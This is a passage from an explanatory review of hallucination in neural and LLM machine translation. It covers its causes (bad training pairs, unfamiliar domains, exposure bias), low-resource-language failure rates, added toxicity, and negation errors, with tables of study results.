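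Motherboard asked two specialists for an explanation. Alexander Rush of Harvard said that a neural system learns to always produce something that looks like human language, so very strange input leads to fluent but unrelated output. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies pointed out that the oddest results came from Somali, Hawaiian and Maori, which have relatively little translated text, and suggested that Google had trained on the Bible. Google declined to say whether it had, so the cause of these well-documented outputs remains an informed guess.

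### Kinds of hallucination

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. Hallucinations under perturbation occur when a small change to the source, such as an extra word, drastically changes the translation. Natural hallucinations occur with an unaltered source.

Natural hallucinations are either detached (fluent but unfaithful) or oscillatory (repeating the same words over and over). Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* that later researchers divided detached output into fully detached, which has nothing to do with the source, and strongly detached, which is still partly related to it. The second example below is from *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, and the other two are from Raunak and colleagues.

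| Type | Meaning of the German source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | Only rigorous checks can detect this | "blood alone moves the wheel of history …" |
| Strongly detached | Turkey's production is 1.3% of China's | "the production in slkei is 1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell" |
| Oscillatory | Production reached 30 million pizzas in 1995 | "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades, but has been …" |

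The prophecies do not fit this scheme neatly, because 19 repetitions of "dog" have no correct translation from Maori.

### One extra word

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, set out to provoke hallucinations deliberately. Later papers cite this work as Lee and colleagues. According to *Hallucination*, an online summary of it, the researchers used the following test on German–English systems:

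1. Translate a sentence and keep it only if the result is reasonably close to the human translation.
2. Insert one token at the beginning, at the end, just before the end or at a random point in the middle. The token may be common, rare, in between or a punctuation mark.
3. Translate the altered sentence. If the new translation has almost no words in common with the old one, count it as a hallucination.

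With greedy search, the researchers could make the system hallucinate on 73 per cent of sentences, and with beam search on 48 per cent. A very small Transformer hallucinated on 15 per cent on average. These figures measure the share of sentences for which a determined tester can find a way to cause a hallucination. Users' typing errors would cause hallucinations much less often.

Raunak and colleagues concluded from the same experiments that an extra word most reliably caused a hallucination when it was placed at the beginning of the sentence. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) describes a similar test on 200 sentences that a Romanian–English system had translated well. An unknown token did more damage than a common Romanian word, and the damage was smaller when the token came later in the sentence.

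Agarwal and colleagues suspected that the part of the network that writes the translation was unstable, so a small disturbance grew with every step. They tested this by replacing its components with a kind that cannot behave chaotically, but hallucinations increased significantly. Of the remedies they tried, adding an altered copy of every training sentence worked best. According to *Hallucination*, however, this protected the system mainly against the types of token and the positions used in training.

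### Memorised sentences

The insertion test shows that a system is fragile without explaining why one sentence breaks and another does not. Raunak and colleagues thought that the fragile sentences were the memorised ones, which a network translates well only because it saw them in training. They trained ten Transformers, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 sentence pairs from a German–English collection of 160,000. They then calculated a value for each pair:

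memorisation = average score of the models trained with the pair − average score of the models trained without it

The score measures how closely a model's output matches the human translation. The pair *mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam* and "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" had a memorisation value of 0.94, because a model not trained on it was unlikely to produce the translation. A plain sentence about people having the same brain had a value of zero.

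The researchers added 30 common words, one at a time, to the start of each of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 randomly chosen others. At least one of the words caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences and in only one of the others. The gap shrank to eight memorised sentences and four others when the researchers measured memorisation only by exact matches with the human translation.

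This correlation does not show that memorisation makes sentences fragile. Several of the most memorised examples are strings of repeated words or bits of arithmetic, which may be fragile because they are odd. The researchers also tested only sentences from the training data, whereas users mostly enter new ones.

### Mismatched sentence pairs

Developers collect much of their training data automatically from the web, and some of the resulting pairs are not translations of each other. To test the effect of such pairs, Raunak and colleagues added about 21,000 wrong ones to their collection of 160,000, making up roughly 12 per cent of the total. They added them in four different patterns, trained a system on each, and examined how each system translated the same 21 sentences. The last column shows the output for a German sentence meaning "That is an unpleasant situation that we want to avoid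 in future".

| Wrong pairs added | German–English result for 21 sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | "this is an unpleasant situation that we 're trying to avoid in the future" |
| Every source and every translation different | 7 hallucinations, none oscillatory | "the us, in particular, is not alone" |
| 21 translations, each paired with 1,000 different sources | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training sentence | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this" |
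| 21 sources, each paired with 1,000 different translations | 16 oscillatory hallucinations | "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades, but …" |
| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | All 21 wrong translations reproduced | "that is what she said" |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative. When the training data paired a few English sentences with many unrelated German ones, the system produced those English sentences for German sentences it had never seen. Translations from Somali that resemble particular Bible verses seem to show the same fault, although nobody outside Google can check this without the training data. When one German sentence had 1,000 unrelated translations, the system could not learn any of them, and it probably produced common English phrases regardless of the source.

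The results from English into German followed the same pattern but were weaker, with ten oscillatory outputs instead of 16 and two copied sentences instead of eight. The test set has only 21 sentences, and the sources in the last two rows of the table were also in the system's training data.

The wrong pairs hardly affected BLEU, the usual measure of quality. On an ordinary German–English test set, the clean system scored 33.65 and the four corrupted ones scored between 33.26 and 34.03. A developer who looked only at BLEU would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

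A fault of this kind can also spread from one system to another, because developers often train new systems on the output of existing ones. In knowledge distillation, a new system learns from an existing system's translations instead of human ones. Raunak and colleagues used an automatic method that looks for suspicious repeats among the translations least similar to their sources. It flagged 41 pairs in the original training collection, 120 after the clean system retranslated the German side, and 688 after the system that tended to copy training sentences did the same. The researchers showed that the bad data multiplied, but they did not train new systems on this output to measure its effect.

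### Unfamiliar subjects

Hallucinations are also common when the text is unlike anything in the training data, as when Koehn and Knowles tested their Koran-trained system on film subtitles. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* measured how common they are in a Transformer and a phrase-based system, both trained on 1.1 million German–English sentence pairs from medicine and tested on software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. One of the researchers judged the translations of 100 sentences per subject without knowing which system had produced them, and rated fluency without seeing the source.

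| Unfamiliar subjects | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Average BLEU | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| Inadequate translations | 57% | 84% |
| Inadequate but at least partly fluent | 4% | 35% |
| Fluent translations, Koran only | 2% | 36% |

The two systems had equally poor BLEU scores, but the neural one was far more likely to mislead readers. It translated a German subtitle meaning "But be subtle about it" as a statement about the pharmacokinetics of a drug in patients with kidney disease. On medical text, only 2 per cent of the neural output and 1 per cent of the phrase-based output were hallucinations. The annotator also labelled 2 per cent of the human translations as hallucinations, so percentages this small mean little. *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports the same contrast for English–German, using an automatic count. Hallucinations were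 rare on familiar subjects and easy to find on others.

Unknown words cannot fully explain why models produce text unrelated to the source. About 20 per cent of the words in the software texts were missing from the medical training data, slightly more than in the Koran or the subtitles. Yet the neural system scored 17.1 BLEU on software, 1.1 on the Koran and 3.4 on subtitles.

A neural system trained on all five subjects raised the average score on the four previously unfamiliar ones from 11.7 to 35.4, so the texts were not impossible to translate. The researchers did not count the hallucinations again, but such a large improvement makes a substantial fall in their number very likely.

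The researchers also tested three remedies that do not require text on the new subject. Training a second system on the first one's output lowered the hallucination rate only from 35 to 33 per cent. When they varied how words were split into pieces during training, the rate was 37 per cent. Reconstruction, which rewards the system if it can rebuild the source from its own translation, lowered the rate to 29 per cent but made the output less fluent.

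### Training only on correct beginnings

The Chinese hamster in the table of examples suggests how a translation can go wrong partway through. The system had correctly written that production was 1.3 per cent of something Chinese. In medical text, "Chinese" often precedes "hamster ovary cell", because drug makers use those cells to make proteins. The system then continued its own sentence as a medical text would, instead of translating the German word for "production".

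Wang and Sennrich argue that ordinary training encourages models to produce text unrelated to the source. During training, the network predicts each token from the source and the correct tokens before it, so it never has to continue a sentence containing its own mistakes. When it translates for a user, it predicts each token from the source and the tokens it has already produced, right or wrong. This mismatch, called exposure bias, could make a network rely too much on its earlier output.

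To test the idea, they gave German–English systems a further round of minimum risk training, in which the network learns from complete translations of its own. For each source sentence, the network draws four translations, and the training program compares each with the human version:

risk = P₁ × loss₁ + P₂ × loss₂ + P₃ × loss₃ + P₄ × loss₄

P is the probability the network gives to a translation, scaled so that the four add up to one, and the loss is 1 minus a version of BLEU. Training changes the network to lower the risk. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two translations, a hallucination with a loss of 1.0 and a decent translation with a loss of 0.4. If both have a probability of 0.5, the risk is 0.7. If the hallucination's probability falls to 0.2, the risk falls to 0.52.

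The systems were trained on medical text, and two annotators judged their translations of text on the four other subjects. The table gives the share of hallucinations for systems trained with label smoothing.

| Beam width | Ordinary training | With minimum risk training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |

At a beam width of 4, minimum risk training removed about a fifth of the hallucinations. Before this training, the model had translated an instruction from the Koran not to listen to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", a typical warning from a medicine leaflet. Afterwards, it produced "Do not apply to dleugner", which is also wrong but contains a mangled German word that a reader would notice.

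Wider beams made hallucinations more frequent, whereas beam search had made them less frequent in the experiments with inserted words. The experiments used different networks, texts and definitions of hallucination, so either result may hold only under its own conditions.

Wang and Sennrich also took random sentences from the medical texts and measured the probability the ordinary system gave each of their words as a translation of an unrelated source on an unfamiliar subject. The system gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, it gave the words of the random sentence about the same probability as those of the correct one. So if the system begins with the wrong words, there is little to correct it. On medical sources, the correct first words had a much larger advantage, and the system rarely began with the wrong ones.

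Minimum risk training changes the sentence beginnings a network learns from, but it also penalises any complete translation that has little in common with the human one. That penalty could reduce hallucinations even if exposure bias did no harm. Wang and Sennrich acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much early mistakes matter, since others had attributed part of the loss of accuracy later in a sentence to linguistic features of the text.

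### Measuring the contribution of the source

If a hallucinating network follows its own text and ignores the source, it should be possible to observe this directly. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network:

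1. Take the token that the network considers most probable and give its score a total relevance of 1.
2. Divide this relevance among the units in the layer below, in proportion to how much each of them raised the score.
3. Repeat the division layer by layer, without gaining or losing any relevance, until it reaches the input tokens.
4. Add up the relevance of the source tokens and, separately, that of the translation written so far.

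For example, a unit with a relevance of 0.4 whose two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its activation would pass 0.3 to the first and 0.1 to the second. At every step of the translation,

source contribution + contribution of the translation so far = 1

The first token depends entirely on the source, because nothing has been generated yet. In an English–French Transformer, the source's contribution then fell as the translation grew longer, with a large drop at the end token. This happens in good translations too, because fewer choices remain near the end of a sentence and the last words have to fit the earlier ones. The drop at the end token is relevant to omissions because it means that the decision to stop depends heavily on the tokens already generated.

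Voita and colleagues then replaced the beginning of the translation with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. The source's contribution dropped sharply at every later position, even when they supplied only one unrelated token. They took this as a sign that the network easily stops relying on the source. They also found that networks trained with more data relied more on the source, and that networks with less exposure bias relied less on their own earlier text.

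A translation can have a high source contribution, or high attention weights, and still be wrong. The method counts only evidence in favour of a token, because when Voita and colleagues gave equal weight to evidence against it, the resulting patterns looked unreasonable. If *nicht* in the medicine leaflet correctly makes "Take" less probable as the first word, that influence does not appear in the measurement. The measure is still useful for spotting hallucinations, and Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) proposed a detector based on it.

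### How strong the evidence is

The experiment with mismatched pairs is the best evidence of a cause, because the systems had the same design and differed little except in those pairs. It shows that mismatched pairs can produce both detached and oscillatory hallucinations. But it used a small collection with many carefully arranged errors, so it cannot show how many of the hallucinations in commercial systems come from bad data.

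Unfamiliar text is the best predictor of hallucinations, with rates of around 35 per cent, compared with 2 per cent or less on familiar text. But this does not fully explain why the network writes something fluent when it could copy the unfamiliar words. The results on exposure bias help to explain this. Wang and Sennrich changed the training method to reduce exposure bias, but about four-fifths of the hallucinations remained, so it is probably a contributing cause and not the main one.

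Researchers have also intervened on the input, by inserting a word, and on the unfinished translation, by supplying a false beginning. These experiments show what can trigger a failure in a trained network, but not what made the network vulnerable. The evidence linking memorisation to hallucinations is only correlational. So is the evidence on attention, although several researchers found that during hallucinations nearly all the weight falls on punctuation or the end of the source. The network may hallucinate because its attention has failed, or a source it cannot interpret may cause both the hallucination and the abnormal attention.

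These causes can work together. An unfamiliar source gives the network little guidance, so it begins with words that are common in its training text. Those words then make a familiar continuation more probable than a faithful one. Mismatched training pairs would worsen the problem, since the network can only learn them by ignoring the source's meaning.

### Remedies

Data cleaning addresses the cause with the strongest evidence. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes a filter that scores each doubtful sentence pair with two translation models trained on clean data, so developers can discard pairs to which the models assign a low probability. Removing bad pairs carries little risk if plenty of good ones remain. The survey lists adding altered sentences to the training data as one of the most common remedies, but notes that developers must first know which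 kinds of hallucination their system produces.

Sequence-level training methods, such as minimum risk training, score whole translations. *Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training* (2020) describes how a Cambridge team used a version that works on whole documents for its entry in that year's biomedical translation contest.

According to *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, domain adaptation (further training on text about the subject to be translated) is very effective even with small amounts of text. It requires knowing the subject in advance. A company that translates its own manuals knows the subject, but the provider of a public translation website can't predict what the next user will enter.

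### What researchers have retested on LLM translators

Almost all of this evidence comes from networks built only for translation, many of them small. Wu, Liu and colleagues found that leading large language models hardly ever hallucinated on the test sets that researchers had assembled from older systems. This suggests that the sentences those systems failed on no longer cause much trouble. The result does not test the causes of hallucination, because fewer sentences may differ from a model's training data when that data is hugely varied.

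They therefore looked for new failures. Four commercial models translated about four million English sentences each into 11 widely used languages. Three other language models (or versions of the same ones) screened the roughly 16 million outputs, and professional linguists checked those that at least two had flagged. The final collection has 5,435 hallucinations, or about one for every 3,000 outputs, though the screening may have missed others.

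Wu, Liu and colleagues use the term more broadly than earlier researchers did. They apply it to output in the wrong language, output left in English, and even a single invented detail, such as a claim that the writer had bought a television box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. Models also still repeat themselves. One correctly translated a sentence about a hotel, then wrote the same Chinese character over and over.

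Researchers have also tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 with small changes to the input. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on mismatched pairs, memorisation or exposure bias with LLM translators, or to have measured the source's contribution in the same way. Repeating the first two experiments would be expensive because they involve training several models that differ only in their data.

The exposure-bias result most needs retesting, because developers now often use reinforcement learning to train language models on their own complete outputs. Minimum risk training, a similar method, reduced hallucinations. But in the tests by Wu, Liu and colleagues, models trained with reinforcement learning seemed more likely to mix languages. Although mixing languages is a different kind of failure and the models differed in many other ways, this finding is a reason not to assume that such training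 always makes translations more faithful.

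## Hallucination in low-resource languages

Wu, Liu and colleagues found about one hallucination in every 3,000 outputs from commercial language models, but they tested only widely used languages. Rates can be far higher for low-resource languages, which have little translated text to train on.

### One network for a hundred languages

Kanuri, a language of north-eastern Nigeria and neighbouring countries, has too little translated text to train a good system on its own. Developers instead train one multilingual network on many language pairs, so that what it learns from well-supplied languages helps with the others. This has greatly improved translation for low-resource languages, but the network's abilities are very uneven. It practises writing English on every pair that includes English, but learns what Kanuri words mean only from the Kanuri pairs. LLM translators are even more uneven,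 because most of their training text is untranslated and much of it is English.

If the network can extract very little from the source, then

p(next token | source, translation so far) ≈ p(next token | translation so far)

and it is simply continuing an English text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The patient has a" it would give "fever" a probability of 0.30 and "cough" 0.25 with no source at all. A French source containing *toux* ("cough") might raise "cough" to 0.95. A Kanuri word for a cough that the network has rarely seen might raise it only to 0.28, so the output is "fever". The English is as fluent as it would be in a correct translation from French, and a reader who knows no Kanuri has no reason to doubt it.

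A single recognised word can make an invented translation more convincing. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, give the example of a Kanuri sentence about Panama making face masks compulsory outdoors. A Gemini model translated it into English as a sentence about the Panama Papers and the hidden assets of the wealthy.

When a network translates from English into a low-resource language, it has been trained on plenty of English but few sentences in the target language, and some of those come from mismatched training pairs. It may output sentences it has memorised instead of translating. The English speaker who sends the translation cannot read it, and the recipient may never see the English original.

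### Rates in the M2M-100 models

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, tested M2M-100, a family of models for 100 languages trained on 7.5 billion sentences from the web. They compared its three sizes with SMaLL100, a smaller model distilled from the largest. Each model translated 2,009 Wikipedia sentences between English and 32 other languages, in both directions. A program then looked for hallucinations:

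1. It estimated how much each translation drew on its source. It flagged those below a cut-off that only 0.02 per cent of translations between well-supplied languages fall under.
2. It dropped any flagged translation that scored well on either of two other automatic measures.
3. It separately flagged poor translations whose most repeated four-word sequence occurred at least two more times than the source's most repeated one.

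The table gives the share of hallucinations, averaged over the translation directions at each resource level. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network.

| Model | Size | Low-resource, average | Low-resource, median | Medium-resource, average | High-resource, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| M2M-100, small | 418 million | 15.2% | 2.9% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
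| M2M-100, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| M2M-100, large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 2.2% | 0.03% | 0% |

The low-resource averages are several times the medians, so a few very bad directions account for most of the hallucinations. Even so, the large model hallucinated at least once in 14 of the 16 low-resource directions. Because the cut-offs are strict, these figures leave out many translations that were wrong but still partly based on the source.

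The large M2M-100 model has almost 29 times as many parameters as the small one. Its average hallucination rate was 87 per cent lower for medium-resource languages but only a quarter lower for low-resource ones, so a larger network evidently cannot make up for a lack of training text. Across all languages, hallucinations were more common in translation out of English than into it. The small model's rates were 6.2 per cent out of English and 1.8 per cent into it. The medium model did better out of English, at 4.1 per cent, but worse into English, at 2.3 per cent.

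SMaLL100 hallucinated much less than the large model it learned from. Its developers trained it on equal amounts of text for every translation direction, whereas languages with plenty of text dominated the original training data. They also shrank the component that writes the translation from 12 layers to three. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that this smaller component made the model rely more on the source. They did measure a higher source contribution, but they did not test the two changes separately. SMaLL100's translations were not always better, however. On a version of BLEU adapted to many languages, it scored 9.4 from English into Welsh, against 26.5 for the large model. It scored higher into Tamil, but still only 9.7, against 3.9.

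Hallucination rates were also very high for some language pairs without English, for which the training data contained little or no translated text. The medium model hallucinated in nearly half of the sentences it translated from Romanian into Armenian and from Afrikaans into Zulu.

In the low-resource directions tested on both medical text and Wikipedia, the large model hallucinated in 0.6 per cent of sentences about COVID-19 and 1.0 per cent of Wikipedia sentences. Earlier experiments had found many more hallucinations on unfamiliar subjects, but they used small systems trained on a single subject. The billions of web sentences used to train a large model probably cover most subjects, but they still include little text in many languages.

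### Abusive words that the source does not contain

More than one in eight of the hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic words, such as obscenities and slurs. The same abusive sentences appeared in the output of different models and as translations of different sources. Guerreiro and colleagues found exact copies of them in the web text that M2M-100's training data came from. SMaLL100 had also learned some of them from its teacher model.

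*No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced Meta's NLLB-200 model for 200 languages, uses the term "added toxicity" for toxic words in a translation whose source has none. Meta's researchers compiled lists of toxic words in all 200 languages and used them to search for such cases automatically. Developers can set the search to avoid false alarms or to miss as few cases as possible. The researchers also used the lists to filter out training pairs in which toxic words appeared on only one side. These pairs are probably mistranslations, since a faithful translation of an abusive sentence would have toxic words on both sides.

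Some of the same researchers later translated 472,000 English sentences about people from different demographic groups into 164 languages. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) found added toxicity in 0 to 5 per cent of the translations, depending on the language, with the highest rates mostly in low-resource languages. In 84 per cent of the languages, toxic words were associated with a low contribution from the source, which would be expected if many of those words were hallucinations. Added toxicity is much rarer in translations of formal text such as encyclopaedia articles.

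Word lists miss insults made of ordinary words, and they can flag a harmless word that has a second, offensive meaning. The people who checked the translations for missed cases were told to mark only variant forms of listed words, so they could not find out how much other abuse the lists had missed.

### ChatGPT and fallback systems

Guerreiro and colleagues also tested the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023. They made small changes to English sentences, such as a misspelling, an extra word or a wrong capital letter, and counted how often a good translation became a terrible one. They could not measure how much ChatGPT drew on the source, because that requires access to a model's internal workings.

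ChatGPT failed in 0.06 per cent of cases for low-resource languages, compared with 0.30 per cent for the large M2M-100 model. For medium-resource languages, the rates were 0.18 and 0.02 per cent respectively. These rates represent only a few sentences per language. The test also used only sentences that every model had translated acceptably before the change, so it provides little evidence about the languages in which the models did worst.

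The two kinds of model failed differently. ChatGPT often wrote in the wrong language, added text or responded that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese. A user would notice these failures. But it also turned a sentence about the use of Italian and Latin into a Croatian one about mysterious figures behind a "Spartacist Alliance". Most of its failures disappeared when the researchers asked for another translation.

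A second system can sometimes correct a failed translation. Guerreiro and colleagues gave other models the sentences on which an M2M-100 model had hallucinated. Models from the same family often failed to correct detached hallucinations, probably because they had learned from the same data. ChatGPT and a 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB improved the translations much more, and NLLB generally did better than ChatGPT for low- and medium-resource languages. ChatGPT almost never produced endless repetition.

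This arrangement depends on detecting the hallucination first. The researchers did so partly by measuring, inside the model, how much the source text contributed to the translation. Users of commercial translation services cannot make that measurement.

### Small models that learn from large ones

Models with billions of parameters are too demanding for many phones and laptops, so developers distil them into smaller ones. Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, used two versions of NLLB-200 to train models of 65 million parameters, each translating in one direction. They worked with English, Swahili, Igbo and Bambara, which is spoken mainly in Mali.

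The small model usually learns from a single beam-search translation of each sentence. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues had the large model produce several translations of each sentence, some by sampling. Small models trained on these translated better than those trained on one translation per sentence, even when the additional translations were worse. The variety might keep a small model from learning any one mistake too firmly, but better average quality does not prove that the model hallucinates less.

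The study therefore measures hallucination separately, by comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. Unrelated sentences should have very different embeddings. But the network that produces the embeddings must represent Bambara accurately, and it is limited by the same shortage of text as the translation model.

The quality of the large model's translations limits what a small model can learn from them. The chrF++ metric scores a translation from 0 to 100 by counting the character sequences and words it shares with a human translation. The smaller NLLB-200 teacher scored 63.5 from Swahili into English, but only 38.6 from Bambara into English and 30.9 from English into Bambara.

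### Pandemic information in 2026

Bansal and colleagues tested more recent systems on 2,100 sentences about COVID-19 and related subjects, translated between English and 36 languages. In May and June 2026 they ran Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, three GPT models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Several of the language models were small, cheap versions, and they switched off extended reasoning in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, so larger models or extended reasoning might give different results.

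A system counted as usable for a language if it scored at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++, and as borderline if it passed only one of the two. The major international languages all had a usable system in both directions. The results were much worse for the 20 languages that the aid organisation Translators without Borders had made a priority. Of these, only Khmer and Lingala had a usable system for translation from English, and about half had one for translation into English. Dinka (spoken in South Sudan), Kanuri, Nigerian Fulfulde, Kinyarwanda and Eritrean Tigrinya had no usable system in either direction.

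To check the thresholds, four people compared samples of machine translations into English with the English originals. They scored each translation from 1 (a critical error or incomprehensible text) to 5. A score of 3 or more counted as usable.

| Source language and system | Verdict by threshold | Critical or incomprehensible | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Microsoft and Gemini | Usable | 0–2% | 95–100% |
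| Lingala, Microsoft | Usable | 7% | 76% |
| Lingala, Gemini | Borderline | 7% | 81% |
| Eritrean Tigrinya, Microsoft | Borderline | 11% | 66% |
| Eritrean Tigrinya, Gemini | Borderline | 7% | 85% |
| Dinka, Gemini | Unusable | 38–60% | 19–33% |

The ranges show how much the four people's judgements of the same 42 sentences differed. The thresholds put the languages in a sensible order, but Microsoft's Lingala system passed both and still got the lowest score for one sentence in 14. An aid agency can use an average score to choose a system, but not to decide which sentences to trust.

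Bansal and colleagues also examined some of the language models' worst translations into English. Hallucinations were common for Dinka and Kanuri, and in many cases a model's output for the whole set of medical conversations was invented. Output often had religious themes, and some was racist, sexist or violent. The analysis was preliminary and did not include rates.

| Source language and model | Meaning of the source | Output |
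|---|---|---|
| Kanuri, GPT-5.4 | Extended surveillance must have an end date | "The people have ten fingers and ten toes …" |
| Nigerian Fulfulde, GPT-4o | Since you have a fever | "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." |
| Dinka, GPT-5.4-mini | Patients with a fever should have an early test for the virus | "People are lazy, foolish, and full of anger and hatred …" |
| Nigerian Fulfulde, Gemini | Several measures are used to quantify mortality | "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll." |

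An aid worker would probably question the first three. The fourth is more dangerous because people made such claims during the pandemic, so it could pass for a real opinion. Hallucinations also occurred in better-supported languages. A Lingala sentence saying that Pakistan would not evacuate its citizens from China was translated as a plan to launch a Pakistani into space with China.

Sometimes the systems failed openly. For 62 per cent of the Dinka sentences, Claude returned a statement that it could not translate them reliably, and Gemini returned nothing for 79 per cent of the sentences it was given to translate into Kanuri. Bansal and colleagues reasonably count these as failures, since the user gets no translation. But a user who can see that the translation failed can look for an interpreter instead of acting on a fluent invention. OpenAI's content filters also blocked 34 per cent of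 GPT-5.4-mini's translations from Dinka. The researchers could not tell whether the filters had misjudged harmless text or the model had produced hate speech.

### Test sentences and everyday text

Most of these figures come from clean written English that professionals translated into the other languages. A test of translation from Dinka therefore uses careful translations into Dinka rather than messages a Dinka speaker wrote on a phone. Everyday messages contain misspellings, dialect and words from other languages, and asylum statements may concern events unlike anything in the training text. None of these studies measured how often systems hallucinate on such material.

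The tests are also small. If a model produces no hallucinations in 2,009 sentences, its true rate could be as high as about one in 670, at 95 per cent confidence. The COVID-19 test set has also been public since 2020, so some models may have trained on it. Bansal and colleagues suspect this for some languages with plenty of training data, where scores were unusually high.

More sentences would help only if people could judge the translations, and qualified annotators are hard to find for many of these languages. The four people who checked the thresholds compared English text with English text, and the researchers assumed that these four could not read the source languages. Nobody in that study judged the translations out of English, the direction in which M2M-100 hallucinated more. HalOmi, a collection of human-labelled translations, covers a few low-resource languages but not most of those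 that aid agencies need.

Commercial systems also change after researchers test them. Google's chrF++ score for translation from Somali into English fell from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then rose to 59.4 in 2026. An agency that chose the system based on its 2023 results could have relied on much worse translations in 2025 without knowing it.

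## Small errors that reverse the meaning: negation, numbers and names

An aid worker will probably suspect a translation that turns a sentence about virus tests into insults about lazy people. A single wrong word is much harder to notice because the rest of the text is right. If the error is in a negation, a dose or a name, the translation can be more dangerous than a garbled one.

### What a missing "not" costs

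Suppose the human translation of a notice has twenty words: "The hospital has said that patients on this ward should not receive the new vaccine until their test results arrive." If a system drops "not" and gets everything else right, 19 of the 20 words are still there, a loss of 5 per cent. BLEU, which also takes account of word sequences and length, falls a little further:

BLEU = 100 × e^(1 − 20/19) × (19/19 × 17/18 × 15/17 × 13/16)^(1/4) ≈ 86.1

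Each fraction is the share of the output's words or word sequences that also occur in the human translation. The table compares this score with the scores of other possible outputs, ignoring capitals and the full stop.

| Output | Meaning | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "not" left out | Reversed | 86.1 |
| "get" instead of "receive" | Unchanged | 85.8 |
| "stated" instead of "said", and "get" instead of "receive" | Unchanged | 70.8 |
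| "Not vaccine new patients this ward until come results test" | Garbled, but the warning survives | 0 |

The most dangerous version gets the highest score.

Ordinary training also fails to distinguish a choice between synonyms from a choice between an instruction and its opposite. For each word of the human translation, the network's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that word. If it gives "receive" a probability of 0.6 because "get" would do just as well, the loss is 0.51. The loss is the same if it gives "not" a probability of 0.6, even though omitting "not" would reverse the instruction.

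Test sets also contain less negation than many other kinds of text. *It's not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) found negation in 9.6 to 20 per cent of the source sentences in the main translation contest's test sets, compared with 29 per cent in books and 27 to 30 per cent in transcripts of conversations. Translating negation badly therefore lowers a system's score less in the contest than it would on those texts.

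### Choosing between a sentence and its opposite

A neural system can calculate the probability of any translation, including one it would never produce. Sennrich (2017) used these probabilities in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?* to test English–German systems on particular kinds of error. His program took correct human translations and changed one thing in each. To reverse the meaning, it added or removed *nicht* ("not"), swapped *ein* ("a") with *kein* ("no"), or added or removed the prefix *un-*, so that *unsicher* ("uncertain") became *sicher* ("certain"). A system passed if it gave the correct version a higher probability than the altered one, which it would do half the time by guessing.

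The table gives the results for the system that had come first in the 2016 contest, on almost 27,000 such pairs.

| Change to the correct German | *nicht* | *ein* / *kein* | *un-* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation added | 97.1% | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| Negation removed | 93.6% | 92.0% | 88.4% |

Overall, the system wrongly scored the altered version higher in 1.3 per cent of cases where the program had added a negation and 7.3 per cent where it had removed one. Sennrich estimated that people would make the second kind of mistake 1.5 per cent of the time, partly because some of the human translations contained errors.

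This result may arise because most sentences in ordinary text are positive, so the network gives a positive sentence a higher probability when it makes too little use of the source. This explanation is more likely than neural systems' preference for short translations, which cannot fully explain the result because Sennrich corrected the probabilities for length and replacing *kein* with *ein* leaves the number of words unchanged.

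Sennrich points out that the test compares only two translations, and the system's own output may differ from both. A system can pass the test and still drop the "not" when it translates the sentence, or fail and translate the sentence correctly.

### Negation in different languages

Hossain and colleagues took the best entry in each of 17 translation directions in the 2018 and 2019 contests and compared its human ratings for sentences with and without negation. The organisers standardise these ratings so that 0 is a rater's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. In Lithuanian–English, negated sentences averaged 0.093 and the others 0.262. In English–Turkish, the averages were 0.094 and 0.308. But in Finnish–English in 2018, negated sentences scored higher, at 0.223 against 0.139.

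The drops in quality of more than 60 per cent mentioned in the paper's abstract are smaller than they sound. In Turkish–English, the rating was 0.045 for all sentences and 0.014 for negated ones. The difference is only about 0.03 standard deviations, but it amounts to a fall of 69 per cent because both ratings are close to zero.

The ratings also reflect every other error in a sentence, so a count of negation errors is more useful. Hossain and colleagues counted them in translations from five languages into English, including only glaring errors of meaning.

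| Source language | Usual way of negating a clause | Negated sentences | Negation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Suffix inside the verb | 460 | 17.2% |
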